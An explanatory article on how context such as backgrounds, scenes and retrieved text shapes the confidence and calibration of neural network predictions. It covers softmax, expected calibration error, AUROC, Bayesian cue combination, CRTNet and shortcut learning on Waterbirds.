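# Context dependence and calibrated confidence in neural network predictions

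## Context, confidence and calibration

A neural network that names an object or answers a question usually attaches a probability to its answer. An image classifier divides 100% among its possible classes. A language model does the same for the possible next words, and it can also write a percentage in its reply. Either kind of probability is called the model's *confidence*, and people use it to decide how much to trust the answer. The network computes it from its whole input, which nearly always includes more than the object or question itself. A photograph of a computer mouse also shows a desk, and a question to a chatbot may come with ten retrieved documents. This context often carries useful information, but it can also make a network confidently misidentify an object that it would have named correctly in a cropped picture.

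### One object in three settings

Suppose three photographs each show a computer mouse. In the first, the mouse is a blurred grey oval beside a keyboard. In the second, it is on the same desk in sharp focus, with its buttons and wheel visible. In the third, an equally sharp mouse sits on the rim of a bathtub, where one would expect a bar of soap.

The mouse is the *target*, the part of the input that the prediction is about. Everything else the network receives is *context*. Here that is the desk or the bathroom, and for a language model it is the prompt examples or retrieved passages that come with a question. The blurred oval is an *ambiguous input* because on its own it could be a mouse or a piece of soap. The sharp mouse is a *clear input* because the target alone determines the answer. Context is *congruent* when it usually accompanies the correct answer, as a desk accompanies a mouse,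 and *incongruent* when it usually accompanies a different one.

High confidence in "mouse" is reasonable for all three photographs, but for different reasons. For the blurred oval, only the desk can justify it, and only to the extent that desks predict mice. If 95 of every 100 such ovals beside keyboards are mice, the right confidence is 95%, and 99.9% is too high. The sharp mice on the desk and the bathtub are both recognizable without the scene. For the one on the bathtub, the error to worry about is high confidence in "soap".

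Congruence is a relation between a context and an answer, so the same image can be congruent for one question and incongruent for another. *ORIC* (2025) uses this to test vision-language models (networks that take images and text together), keeping each image and changing only the object in the question. For one rural scene, it replaced "Is there a truck in the image?" with a question about a sheep, although the only animal in the image was a cow. Models that did well on the original questions were considerably less accurate on the altered ones.

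Context helps more when the target itself provides less information. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, showed people photographs for 200 milliseconds and had them type a word for one marked object. With the surroundings removed, people named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Restoring the full scene multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects and by 1.1 for the largest. When the researchers pasted objects into scenes typical of another class, people did worse than with almost no scene.

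In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) ran a test similar to the three mouse photographs on vision-language models. They erased an object from a photograph, painted in a replacement that suited the scene well, moderately or badly, and asked the models to name it. Accuracy was about 80% for the original objects, 50% for well-suited replacements and 40% for the rest. The drop from 80% to 50% is hard to attribute to a misfit with the scene, because those replacements did fit, or to the painting, because repainted objects of the original kind stayed near 80%. The further drop from 50% to 40% is a better estimate of the effect of a misfit. Visual noise over the target had a much larger effect. At a medium noise level, the models still named half of the original objects but almost none of the replacements, as one would expect if they were relying on what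 usually appears in that spot.

### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the *logit*, which can be any number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Suppose the only classes are "mouse" and "soap", with logits 4 and 1. Then $e^4 \approx 54.6$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$, and "mouse" gets 54.6 / 57.3, or 95%. Logits of 14 and 11 give the same 95%, because the extra factor $e^{10}$ cancels. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, draw attention to this property because it matters for context: a background that raises every logit equally may make up much of each score and still have no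 effect on the answer. Only differences between logits count.

For a common type of image classifier, Setpal and Liu write each logit as a sum of two parts, one from the region of the object and one from the region of the context. (The split applies to the network's final feature map, whose cells also draw on neighbouring pixels, so it is not quite a split of the photograph itself.) With invented numbers, the three mouse photographs might look like this:

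| Photograph | From the object (mouse, soap) | From the scene (mouse, soap) | Logits (mouse, soap) | Answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred, on the desk | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 4, 1 | mouse, 95% |
| Sharp, on the desk | 4, 0 | 3, 0 | 7, 0 | mouse, 99.9% |
| Sharp, on the bathtub | 4, 0 | 0, 7 | 4, 7 | soap, 95% |

The model gives 95% confidence for both the blurred mouse and the mouse on the bathtub, even though the scene resolved a real ambiguity in the first case and outweighed clear evidence in the second. Most methods in this field try to recover that difference from information other than the confidence score.

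Real classifiers make the bathtub error. Setpal and Liu tested a fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most training photographs show waterbirds by the water and landbirds on land. The network was right on 98% of images with the usual pairing and on 41% of those with the pairing reversed, which is worse than chance. A *context shift* like this one occurs when the pairing of classes and contexts changes between training and use.

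### Calibration and the expected calibration error

A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. In *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026), a fine-tuned language model answered a set of commonsense questions accurately but with a median logit margin of 22.1. Under softmax, that margin makes the leading option about four billion times as probable as its rival, and no model is that reliable on commonsense questions. Combining the fine-tuned model's logits with those of a second model cut the median margin to 3.8, a ratio of about 45 to 1.

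Nobody can check calibration on a single answer. As Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, points out, accuracy exists only for a set of predictions, so calibration is a property of a model on a dataset. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_i$, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

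$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{|B_i|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_i) - \mathrm{conf}(B_i)\bigr|$$

Here is the sum for 100 invented predictions in three bins:

| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.96 | 50 | 41 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **Total** | **100** | **76** | | | **ECE = 0.12** |

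This model is underconfident at 60% and overconfident above that. Its average confidence is 84% and its accuracy is 76%, a difference of only 8 points, because the underconfident bin offsets some of the overconfidence in the others. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so errors in different bins cannot cancel. Errors within a bin can still cancel, so some researchers ask for calibration within each group, such as familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, add that ECE is sensitive to bin size.

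More context can improve accuracy without improving calibration. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) reports that language models generally classify more accurately with more worked examples in the prompt, but their calibration error changes erratically and sometimes grows.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Valdenegro-Toro also describes a trivial way to get a perfect ECE. A model that is right 76% of the time can assign 76% confidence to every answer. Its calibration error is then zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

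A different measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), detects this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The model that always reports 76% scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

It is just as easy to construct the opposite failure, in which a model ranks its answers perfectly but its probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose a model gives five answers, three correct ones at 99%, 97% and 96% confidence and two wrong ones at 95% and 90%. In all six pairings of a correct answer with a wrong one, the correct answer has the higher confidence, so AUROC is 1. Yet average confidence is 95.4% and accuracy is 60%, so ECE is 0.35 with all five answers in one bin.

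That fault is comparatively harmless, because a correction that lowers the confidences while keeping their order can repair it. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, works this way when there are two classes. If the wrong answer at 95% rises to 98%, however, it overtakes two of the correct answers, and AUROC drops to 4/6, or 0.67. A network that mistakes a mouse for soap with 98% confidence makes this kind of error, and no order-preserving correction can move that error below the correct answers.

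### Ambiguity and lack of knowledge

A probability distribution can be concentrated on one answer or spread over several. *Entropy* measures the spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, a 95 to 5 split has 0.29 bits, and a distribution with all its probability on one answer has zero.

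An even split can arise for different reasons. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili should answer 50/50 to both, with an entropy of 1 bit each. The uncertainty about the coin is *aleatoric* because the available input does not determine the answer, and further study of coins will not help. The uncertainty about the word is *epistemic* because the person has not learned it and could look it up in a dictionary. Since the entropy is the same in both cases, it cannot distinguish them by itself, as Gillis and Trappenberg note. The usual remedy is to compare the outputs of several networks and split the entropy into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part.

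Whether an uncertainty is aleatoric depends on the model's inputs. A network that receives only cropped grey ovals, half of them computer mice and half soap, cannot justify a prediction more confident than 50/50, however long it trains. If it receives the whole photograph, it can assign 95% probability to "mouse" for ovals beside keyboards. The entropy for those ovals falls from 1 bit to 0.29, although the ovals themselves have not changed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two classes that overlap when plotted on one feature and separate completely when a second is added. They conclude that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty have a definite meaning only once the inputs, outputs and family of models are fixed.

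Context reduces uncertainty on average, but it can increase it in a particular case. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of an apartment whose listed features put the chance of a sale near zero. Learning that it is a Park Avenue penthouse moves the chance towards one half, which raises the uncertainty. Similarly, seeing an apparently obvious mouse on a shop shelf full of novelty soaps would be a good reason to be less sure that it is a mouse. Lower confidence after seeing the context is therefore not always a fault.

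Context also has a drawback. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that extra features tend to lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because the model has more to learn and needs more data to learn it. A network that takes whole photographs as input has to learn how scenes and objects go together, and its training data may not include a mouse on a bathtub.

Collecting more data is the standard way to reduce epistemic uncertainty, and many authors define the term as uncertainty that more data can reduce. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some of it remains however much data comes from the same source, and disappears only when the source changes. The Waterbirds problem seems to fit this description. In one version of the dataset, Waterbirds-100, every training photograph shows either a waterbird by the water or a landbird on land. More photographs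 like these would not reveal whether the label refers to the bird or the background, but one labelled photograph of a duck in a forest would.

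## How context settles an ambiguous input

Suppose a photograph of a workshop shows a blurred object with a handle and a barrel, which could be a drill or a hairdryer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, determines how much the workshop should affect how we identify the object, both in this case and when the object is in sharp focus and plainly a hairdryer.

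### Odds from the context, evidence from the target

Write $t$ for the appearance of the target and $c$ for the context. For the class "drill", Bayes' rule is

$$P(\text{drill}\mid t,c)=\frac{P(t\mid \text{drill},c)\;P(\text{drill}\mid c)}{P(t\mid c)}$$

Dividing this by the same expression for "hairdryer" cancels the denominator and leaves the odds between the two classes:

$$\frac{P(\text{drill}\mid t,c)}{P(\text{hairdryer}\mid t,c)}=\frac{P(\text{drill}\mid c)}{P(\text{hairdryer}\mid c)}\times\frac{P(t\mid \text{drill},c)}{P(t\mid \text{hairdryer},c)}$$

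The first factor on the right is the odds from the context, before anyone looks at the object. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often a drill would look like this with how often a hairdryer would.

Suppose workshops contain nine drills for every hairdryer, so the context gives odds of 9:1 for a drill. A blur that both objects produce equally often has a likelihood ratio of 1:1. Multiplying the two leaves the odds at 9:1, a 90% probability of a drill. If the image is sharp and its appearance is 999 times as common among hairdryers as among drills, the odds become 9:999, or about 1:111, and the probability of a drill is 0.9%. The table adds two cases in between and assumes that drills and hairdryers are equally common overall.

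| Appearance of the target | Likelihood ratio (drill : hairdryer) | "Drill", target alone | "Drill", in the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 1:1 | 50% | 90% |
| Somewhat like a hairdryer | 1:9 | 10% | 50% |
| Very like a hairdryer | 1:99 | 1% | 8.3% |
| Clearly a hairdryer | 1:999 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The workshop multiplies the odds of "drill" by nine in every row. This raises the probability by 40 percentage points for the blurred shape and by less than one point for the clear hairdryer. Context can rightly outweigh a clear target, but here it would have to favour drills by more than 999:1.

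Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The workshop contributes ln 9, or 2.2, and the clear hairdryer contributes −6.9. With two classes, the logarithm of the odds is the difference between the two logits, so a classifier that adds a scene score to an object score can in principle apply Bayes' rule exactly. Its confidence is wrong if either score is too large or too small.

### Independence and double counting

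The likelihood ratio in the formula still depends on the context, so an observer would have to know how drills look in workshops, in kitchens, and in every other setting. The usual simplification is to assume that target and context are independent given the class, or $P(t\mid \text{drill},c)=P(t\mid \text{drill})$. This means that once we know the object is a drill, knowing the room doesn't help us predict how the drill looks. The same likelihood ratio can then be used in every room.

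Dim light does no harm if it blurs drills and hairdryers equally, because the ratio stays at 1:1. The assumption fails when the room changes what one of the classes looks like. If the hairdryers in workshops are mostly heavy old models used for drying paint, they look more like drills than the average hairdryer does, and the ratio of 1:999 is too extreme for a workshop.

A similar assumption, that clues are independent, can make an observer overconfident when the context contains several of them. Suppose a workbench alone puts the odds that a blurred object is a drill at 9:1, and so does a wall of hanging tools. If both only indicate that the room is a workshop, the wall adds nothing once the observer has seen the bench, and the probability of a drill stays at 90%. An observer who treats the clues as independent multiplies the odds and gets 81:1, or 98.8%. The table shows the effect of counting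 the same clue more times.

| Times the clue is counted | Odds from the context | "Drill" for the blurred shape | "Drill" for the clear hairdryer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:1 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 81:1 | 98.8% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 729:1 | 99.9% | 42% |
| 4 | 6,561:1 | 99.98% | 87% |

The answer for the blurred shape never changes, though the confidence is wrong. But counting one clue four times is enough to reverse the answer for the clear hairdryer. This matters for image networks because almost every patch of a workshop photograph contains evidence of the workshop.

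Training can correct the error. The usual training loss, *cross-entropy*, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. If 90% of the blurred shapes are drills, a model that always assigns 98.8% to "drill" has an average loss of 0.45, while one that assigns 90% has a loss of 0.33. Training therefore favours the lower, accurate probability, provided the training data contain enough such shapes and the clues remain correlated in the same way after training.

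### How closely models follow the rule

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) tested whether four open-weight vision-language models combine evidence in this way. The researchers gave each model a question with a text passage and an image that supported different answers. For example, when the question was "What color is the sky?", the passage described a grey sky and the image showed a blue one. The researchers blurred the image in steps and replaced a growing share of the passage with random words. They measured each model's odds between the two answers with both sources present, with each source alone, and with only the question.

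If a model treats the passage and the image as independent sources, its log-odds with both present should equal the log-odds from the passage alone plus those from the image alone, minus those from the question alone. The subtraction keeps the model's initial leaning from being counted twice, since each single-source measurement already includes it. This rule predicted the models' preferences moderately well, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation that a rule explains) between 0.48 and 0.72. Adding one fitted weight for text and another for images raised $R^2$ to between 0.69 and 0.86. A rule that followed the more confident source did worse than either.

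To test whether the sources acted independently, Barua and colleagues also let the effect of one depend on the other, which improved $R^2$ by at most 0.001. The models thus came close to adding up the evidence from each source, but a source shifted the answer by a different amount in combination than it did alone.

The fitted weights also show that text can influence a model's answer more than an image does, even when the model gives text evidence less weight. On photographs of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5 gave text evidence about two thirds of the weight of visual evidence. But the passages supplied 2.9 times as much evidence by the model's own measure, so the text still contributed about twice as much to the average answer. Neither answer was the correct one in this experiment, so the results describe how models combine evidence, not whether their final confidence is justified.

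In an experiment in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), models estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line from an image and a sentence that disagreed slightly. An ideal observer gives more weight to the cue with smaller errors, so the correct weights could be calculated from each model's errors with a single cue. The models' average weights on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the correct weights ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. The two models that read the ruler worst also fell furthest below the correct weights, so they discounted the image even more than their poor reading of it warranted. Accuracy with one source does not guarantee that a model combines sources well either. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025), GPT-5 Mini was perfectly accurate with text but integrated visual cues inefficiently.

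The experiments by Merlo and colleagues with replaced objects come closer to the hairdryer in the workshop. For objects with little relation to their scene, the small model LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B was right 38% of the time, and covering the scene with the heaviest visual noise left that figure unchanged. With moderate noise over the object, accuracy was 4% when the scene stayed clean and 10% when the noise covered the scene as well. The misleading scene therefore measurably lowered accuracy only when the object was hard to see, as Bayes' rule predicts. A suitable scene helped only a little. With the heaviest noise over the original objects, the model named 23% of them in a clean scene and 20% in a noisy one. With moderate noise, the clean scene gave no advantage.

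### People and networks in the same scenes

In an experiment that predates today's vision-language models, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, compared people with image networks on 15,773 synthetic images of 36 kinds of household object. A simulator of furnished apartments let them change one aspect of the context at a time. There were six conditions:

- the object in its usual surroundings;
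- the object floating a metre higher;
- the object in an unusual place;
- the object both floating and in an unusual place;
- the object enlarged;
- the object with no surroundings.

Each experiment had about 400 participants and used the same brief exposure and typed answers as the study by Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman.

In *Context-Robust Object Recognition via Object Manipulations in a Synthetic 3D Environment*, a thesis on the same project, Karev (2021) reports that people named objects correctly 71% of the time. Their accuracy was 66% for objects smaller than two degrees of visual angle (about the width of a thumb at arm's length) and 76% for larger ones. On average, accuracy was higher in usual surroundings than in the other conditions, by 19.5 percentage points for small objects and 10.7 for large ones.

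Accuracy was lowest, lower even than with no surroundings, when an object was both floating and out of place. When the object was only floating or only out of place, people did better than with no surroundings. Karev suggests that even an odd room leads people to expect a household object. In Bayesian terms, a kitchen still rules out sheep and aeroplanes, so it can help people identify a mug even if the mug is floating.

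Bomatter and colleagues trained their networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on the 16 classes that appeared in both the training and test images. Their own network, CRTNet, receives both the object and the scene. Across the six conditions and two object sizes, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy, compared with 0.66 for DenseNet, a standard classifier that received only the cropped object. Each correlation is based on only twelve averages, half of them for small objects, so part of it may simply reflect lower accuracy on small objects. After training on images from the simulator, CRTNet correctly named 80% of the objects in their usual surroundings.

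Karev also tested the networks on the cut-and-paste photographs that Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman had made for their human experiment. Besides the original scenes, these include objects pasted into another photograph, which may or may not contain an object of the same class, and objects with everything outside their bounding box turned grey. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Object size | Who or what | Original scene | Other scene, same class present | Other scene, class absent | Box only |
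|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 degree | People | 56.0 | 18.8 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| | CRTNet | 50.2 | 43.9 | 10.6 | 17.4 |
| | DenseNet | 13.1 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 12.5 |
| About 4 degrees | People | 78.9 | 66.0 | 38.8 | 62.0 |
| | CRTNet | 91.5 | 87.3 | 51.1 | 76.6 |
| | DenseNet | 67.1 | 62.3 | 55.4 | 67.1 |
| About 8 degrees | People | 88.7 | 70.7 | 59.0 | 77.4 |
| | CRTNet | 92.9 | 87.7 | 66.4 | 83.0 |
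| | DenseNet | 74.9 | 67.2 | 63.5 | 74.9 |

People gain most from the original scene when the object is small, as Bayes' rule predicts. But a scene of the wrong kind lowers their accuracy by 18 points even on the largest objects. Ideal use of context could produce some of that loss, because Bayes' rule minimizes errors when objects and scenes occur together at their natural rates, and this test consists entirely of unusual pairings. Someone following the rule would therefore misname nearly every object that still looks ambiguous after 200 milliseconds. Pasting an object into a new scene also alters edges and lighting, which could make the object harder to recognize.

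People and CRTNet differ most when the smallest objects are placed in a new scene that contains the same class. Human accuracy drops from 56% to 19%, while CRTNet's drops only from 50% to 44%. The new scene still suggests the right class, so people must have lost some other information, plausibly the object's position or its scale relative to the surroundings. CRTNet apparently depended on these much less.

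Recent comparisons use shapes that have no correct name. In *SceneGram*, Junker and Zarrieß (2025) showed people tangrams, abstract figures made of a few geometric pieces, next to three pictures of a scene such as a beach or a bathroom. Ten people described each of 37 tangrams with each of ten kinds of scene, and ten more saw the tangrams next to plain patches of colour. For one shape, four of the ten people who saw the plain patches named a crab and none named a sink. Seven of the ten who saw it with the beach said crab, and five of the ten who saw it with the bathroom said sink. The beach multiplied the odds of "crab" by about 3.5, although that figure is very rough with only ten people per group.

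Across all the shapes, the scene had a modest effect. "Person" was the most common name, or tied for it, in every setting except the mountains, presumably because some tangrams look like a person wherever they appear. The vision-language model LLaVA gave less varied answers than people did. For the shape that could be a crab or a sink, its 72-billion-parameter version gave "house" eight times out of ten beside the bathroom and seven out of ten beside the plain patches. The 7-billion-parameter version gave "bathtub" six times and "bathroom" twice, which suggests that it sometimes named the scene instead of the shape. Merlo and colleagues, summarizing this work, conclude that scenes influence the models' descriptions less than people's.

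Models differ in whether the surrounding scene helps them recognize an object. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), masking the background raised the share of objects a LLaVA model recognized from 62% to 71% but lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%.

### CRTNet and the decision to trust the target

Applying Bayes' rule requires separate measures of the evidence from the target and the evidence from the context, but ordinary training images mix them. *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations* gives the example of a network that may learn the kitchen as part of a microwave oven because the kitchen photographs always contain one. People often see an object leave a scene or move against a still background, so they have a chance to learn the object and its surroundings separately.

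CRTNet, short for Context-aware Recognition Transformer Network, separates them by design. One part of the network receives a crop of the target and computes class probabilities $y_t$ from it. Another part receives the crop and the whole image. It divides the image into a grid of 49 regions, and a transformer (a network that learns which parts of its input to draw on) combines information from these regions with the target's features. The result is a second set of class probabilities, $y_{tc}$. The final prediction is a weighted average:

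$$y_p = p\,y_t + (1-p)\,y_{tc}$$

A small network computes the weight $p$, which lies between 0 and 1, from the target's features alone. The weight should be near 0 for a blurred drill, so that the workshop can influence the prediction, and near 1 for a clear hairdryer.

Nobody labels the training images as ambiguous or clear, so CRTNet has to learn $p$ from its errors. Let $q_t$ and $q_{tc}$ be the probabilities that the two predictions give to the correct class. The cross-entropy of the final prediction is $L=-\ln\bigl(p\,q_t+(1-p)\,q_{tc}\bigr)$, and its slope with respect to $p$ is

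$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p}=-\frac{q_t-q_{tc}}{p\,q_t+(1-p)\,q_{tc}}$$

Gradient descent raises $p$ when the crop alone gives the correct class more probability than the crop and scene together, and lowers $p$ in the opposite case. Over many images, $p$ comes to reflect which kinds of target the network recognizes better without the scene. A separate loss on $y_t$ trains only the crop classifier, and another on $y_{tc}$ trains the transformer and the layers that extract features. Karev reports that the network was more accurate this way than when the loss on $y_t$ also trained the feature layers.

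This procedure has a weakness when trained on ordinary photographs, where the scene nearly always suits the object. $q_{tc}$ may be as high as $q_t$ even for clear targets, and training would then do little to raise $p$ for them. The results on cut-and-paste images are consistent with this. For objects of about 4 degrees, CRTNet's accuracy falls from 76.6% with the box only to 51.1% in a scene without the class, a loss of 25.5 points. DenseNet loses 11.7 points on the same images, although it receives only the crop, so background pixels inside the box must account for part of the loss. The remaining 14 points are a rough estimate of how much the wrong scene lowered CRTNet's accuracy despite the protection that $p$ should give.

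Karev notes that CRTNet with $p$ fixed at 1 would be essentially DenseNet, so comparing the two shows roughly how much CRTNet gains from the scene. In original scenes, CRTNet is 37 points more accurate than DenseNet on the smallest objects and 18 points more accurate on the largest. In scenes without the class, the two are within 5 points of each other at every size. CRTNet also leads by 8 points on the largest objects when only the box is visible, so some of its advantage does not come from the scene.

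Averaging also differs from Bayes' rule, which multiplies odds. If $y_t$ and $y_{tc}$ both give "drill" a probability of 90%, their average is 90% for any value of $p$. That is right if the two predictions rest on the same information, but if they rested on independent evidence, the right figure would be 98.8%. Averaging avoids double counting at this step but is underconfident when the sources are independent. The transformer can still count a clue twice when it computes $y_{tc}$.

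The design depends on $p$ being reliable, but $p$ is the output of a neural network, which tends to be overconfident like any other. Suppose the crop of a blurred drill resembles a hairdryer, so that $y_t$ gives "drill" only 10%, while $y_{tc}$ gives it 90% because the scene is a workshop. With $p$ at 0.1, the final probability of "drill" is 82%. If $p$ is wrongly 0.9, it is 18%, and the network confidently reports a hairdryer even though the scene contained the information to correct it. If $p$ is too low, the network can make the opposite error and label a clear hairdryer a drill because it is in a workshop. $p$ also cannot reflect how strong the evidence from a particular scene is, because it depends only on the target's features.

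Training examples with misleading context can teach a network when to ignore the context. Islah, Etter and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to combine top-down context and feed-forward representations under ambiguity*, generated images that blended two handwritten digits. The network received each image with a separate context signal that favoured a particular digit. Its training included clear and blended digits with helpful or irrelevant signals, and clear digits with signals that contradicted them.

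In this network, the context signal can strengthen a feature that the image has already activated, but it cannot activate one that the image leaves at zero. Accuracy on blended digits was 46.3% without context and 98.5% with a helpful signal. On clear digits, it was 97.9% with an irrelevant signal and 96.0% with a contradictory one, a loss of only 1.9 points. Comparable networks without the special connection were about 2 points less accurate on clear digits with contradictory signals and about as accurate in the other conditions. Since those networks trained on the same examples, most of the resistance to misleading context probably came from the training data, which included far more contradictory pairings than a collection of ordinary photographs would.

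## Why image classifiers become overconfident about clear objects

Even when a duck is in sharp focus, an image classifier may label it a landbird with high confidence if it is standing in a forest, because the forest contributes to the same logits as the duck. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) mentions similar errors in networks that recognized horses by a copyright watermark and pneumonia by a metal token. Backgrounds are a more common source of such errors, and for some networks one can calculate how much of each logit comes from the background.

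### Adding up the bird and the background

Setpal and Liu studied convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, whose final steps are simple. The network turns a photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each holding a list of feature values. It averages every feature over the 49 cells, then computes the logit of each class as a weighted sum of the averages. Both steps are linear, so their order makes no difference:

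$$z_k=\sum_j w_{kj}\Bigl(\frac{1}{49}\sum_i a_{ij}\Bigr)=\sum_i\Bigl(\frac{1}{49}\sum_j w_{kj}\,a_{ij}\Bigr)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in cell $i$, and $w_{kj}$ is the weight of that feature for class $k$. The bracket on the right is one cell's contribution to the class. Adding up the cells that cover the bird gives the bird's part of the logit, and the other cells give the background's part. Draelos and Carin proved that such a sum exists for any convolutional network that ends in a single linear layer. If that layer also adds a constant to each class's logit, the constant belongs to no location and has to stay separate.

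The sum is exact for cells but not for pixels. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) altered an image in small steps to push the features in one cell towards zero, and recorded which pixels changed. In the deep network ResNet-101, some cells depended mainly on one part of the object, such as a bear's head, while others depended on the whole body and the scenery around it.

The invented example below shows the difference between the two logits for the same bird each time. Positive numbers favour "waterbird" and negative numbers favour "landbird".

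| Background | From the bird | From the background | Total | Answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | +2 | 0 | +2 | waterbird, 88% |
| Water | +2 | +4 | +6 | waterbird, 99.8% |
| Land | +2 | −4 | −2 | landbird, 88% |

The land background reverses the answer and leaves the confidence exactly where it was for the bird alone.

Whether the background has too much weight here depends on the training data. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by combining photographs of birds with separate photographs of land and water. In the standard version, 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds appear on land. The odds of a landbird are therefore 62:1, and the natural logarithm of 62 is 4.1, so −4 is about right when the bird cannot be made out. (Water should get only +1.7, because 1,057 waterbirds and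 184 landbirds appear there.) When the bird is clear, the +2 is far too low, because it corresponds to odds of only about 7:1 for a bird that anyone familiar with birds would recognize at once.

### What cross-entropy rewards

Let $o$ and $c$ be the amounts that the object and the context contribute towards the correct class. The cross-entropy loss for one image, and its slope with respect to each contribution, are

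$$L=\ln\bigl(1+e^{-(o+c)}\bigr),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial o}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial c}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{\,o+c}}$$

The two slopes are identical, so a small increase in evidence lowers the loss by the same amount whether it comes from the bird or the background. With +2 from the bird and nothing from the background, the loss is 0.127. Adding +4 from the background cuts it to 0.0025. Raising the bird's contribution to +6 instead would cut it by the same amount, so which contribution grows depends on which the network learns more easily.

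If a network first learns to recognize ducks by their background, further training does little to teach it what the bird looks like. The slope of the log loss has magnitude 0.119 when the log-odds of the right class are +2 and 0.0025 when they are +6, about 48 times smaller. At +6, the network already assigns 99.8% probability to the right class, so a better representation of ducks would hardly reduce the loss.

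Some exceptions in the training data do not necessarily prevent this. Suppose 95% of the backgrounds in a training set match the bird, and the bird's contribution is fixed at +2. A network that ignores the background classifies every image correctly and has an average loss of 0.127. If the background instead contributes 4 points in the direction it suggests, the network gets all the mismatched images wrong, but its average loss falls to 0.109. The less accurate network has the lower cross-entropy because its extra confidence on the 95% reduces the loss more than its errors on the 5% increase it.

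A network may rely on the background even when a clear bird is enough to settle the label and bring the loss close to zero. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found this kind of reliance in a linear model with 300 inputs. One input always equalled the label. A second, the shortcut, matched the label in 90% of the training examples and was ten times as large. The rest were random noise. After 50,000 passes through 1,000 examples, the model classified all of its training data correctly. On new data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, it was right in fewer than 40% of cases.

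Puli and colleagues trace this to the kind of solution that gradient descent tends to find. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, training with cross-entropy converges towards the smallest weights that keep every example at least a fixed distance, or *margin*, from the boundary. An input ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, so the model can use a large shortcut with little weight. It then memorizes the exceptions by using the noise in those particular examples. Puli and colleagues prove that the model will depend more on the shortcut than on the reliable input if the exceptions are few enough, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut is large enough.

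The theorem is about linear models, although the same paper reports similar behaviour in neural networks. It fits the Waterbirds case fairly well if we treat a forest that fills most of the 49 cells as the larger input. It also means that perfect training accuracy is not evidence that a network has learned to recognize the bird.

Their remedy is a loss that starts to rise again once the margin passes a set threshold. This removes the incentive to add background evidence to an answer that is already correct, and pushes all examples towards the same margin. In the linear task, if there are more examples than inputs, a model with equal margins on every example must use only the reliable input. The proof requires some training examples where the shortcut doesn't match the label, because otherwise a model can achieve equal margins from the shortcut alone.

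### When the bird and the background always agree

In the Waterbirds-100 training set, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) reports 3,694 landbirds and 1,101 waterbirds. Since the labels could refer to either the bird or the background, a network that learns to recognize water can still label every training image correctly.

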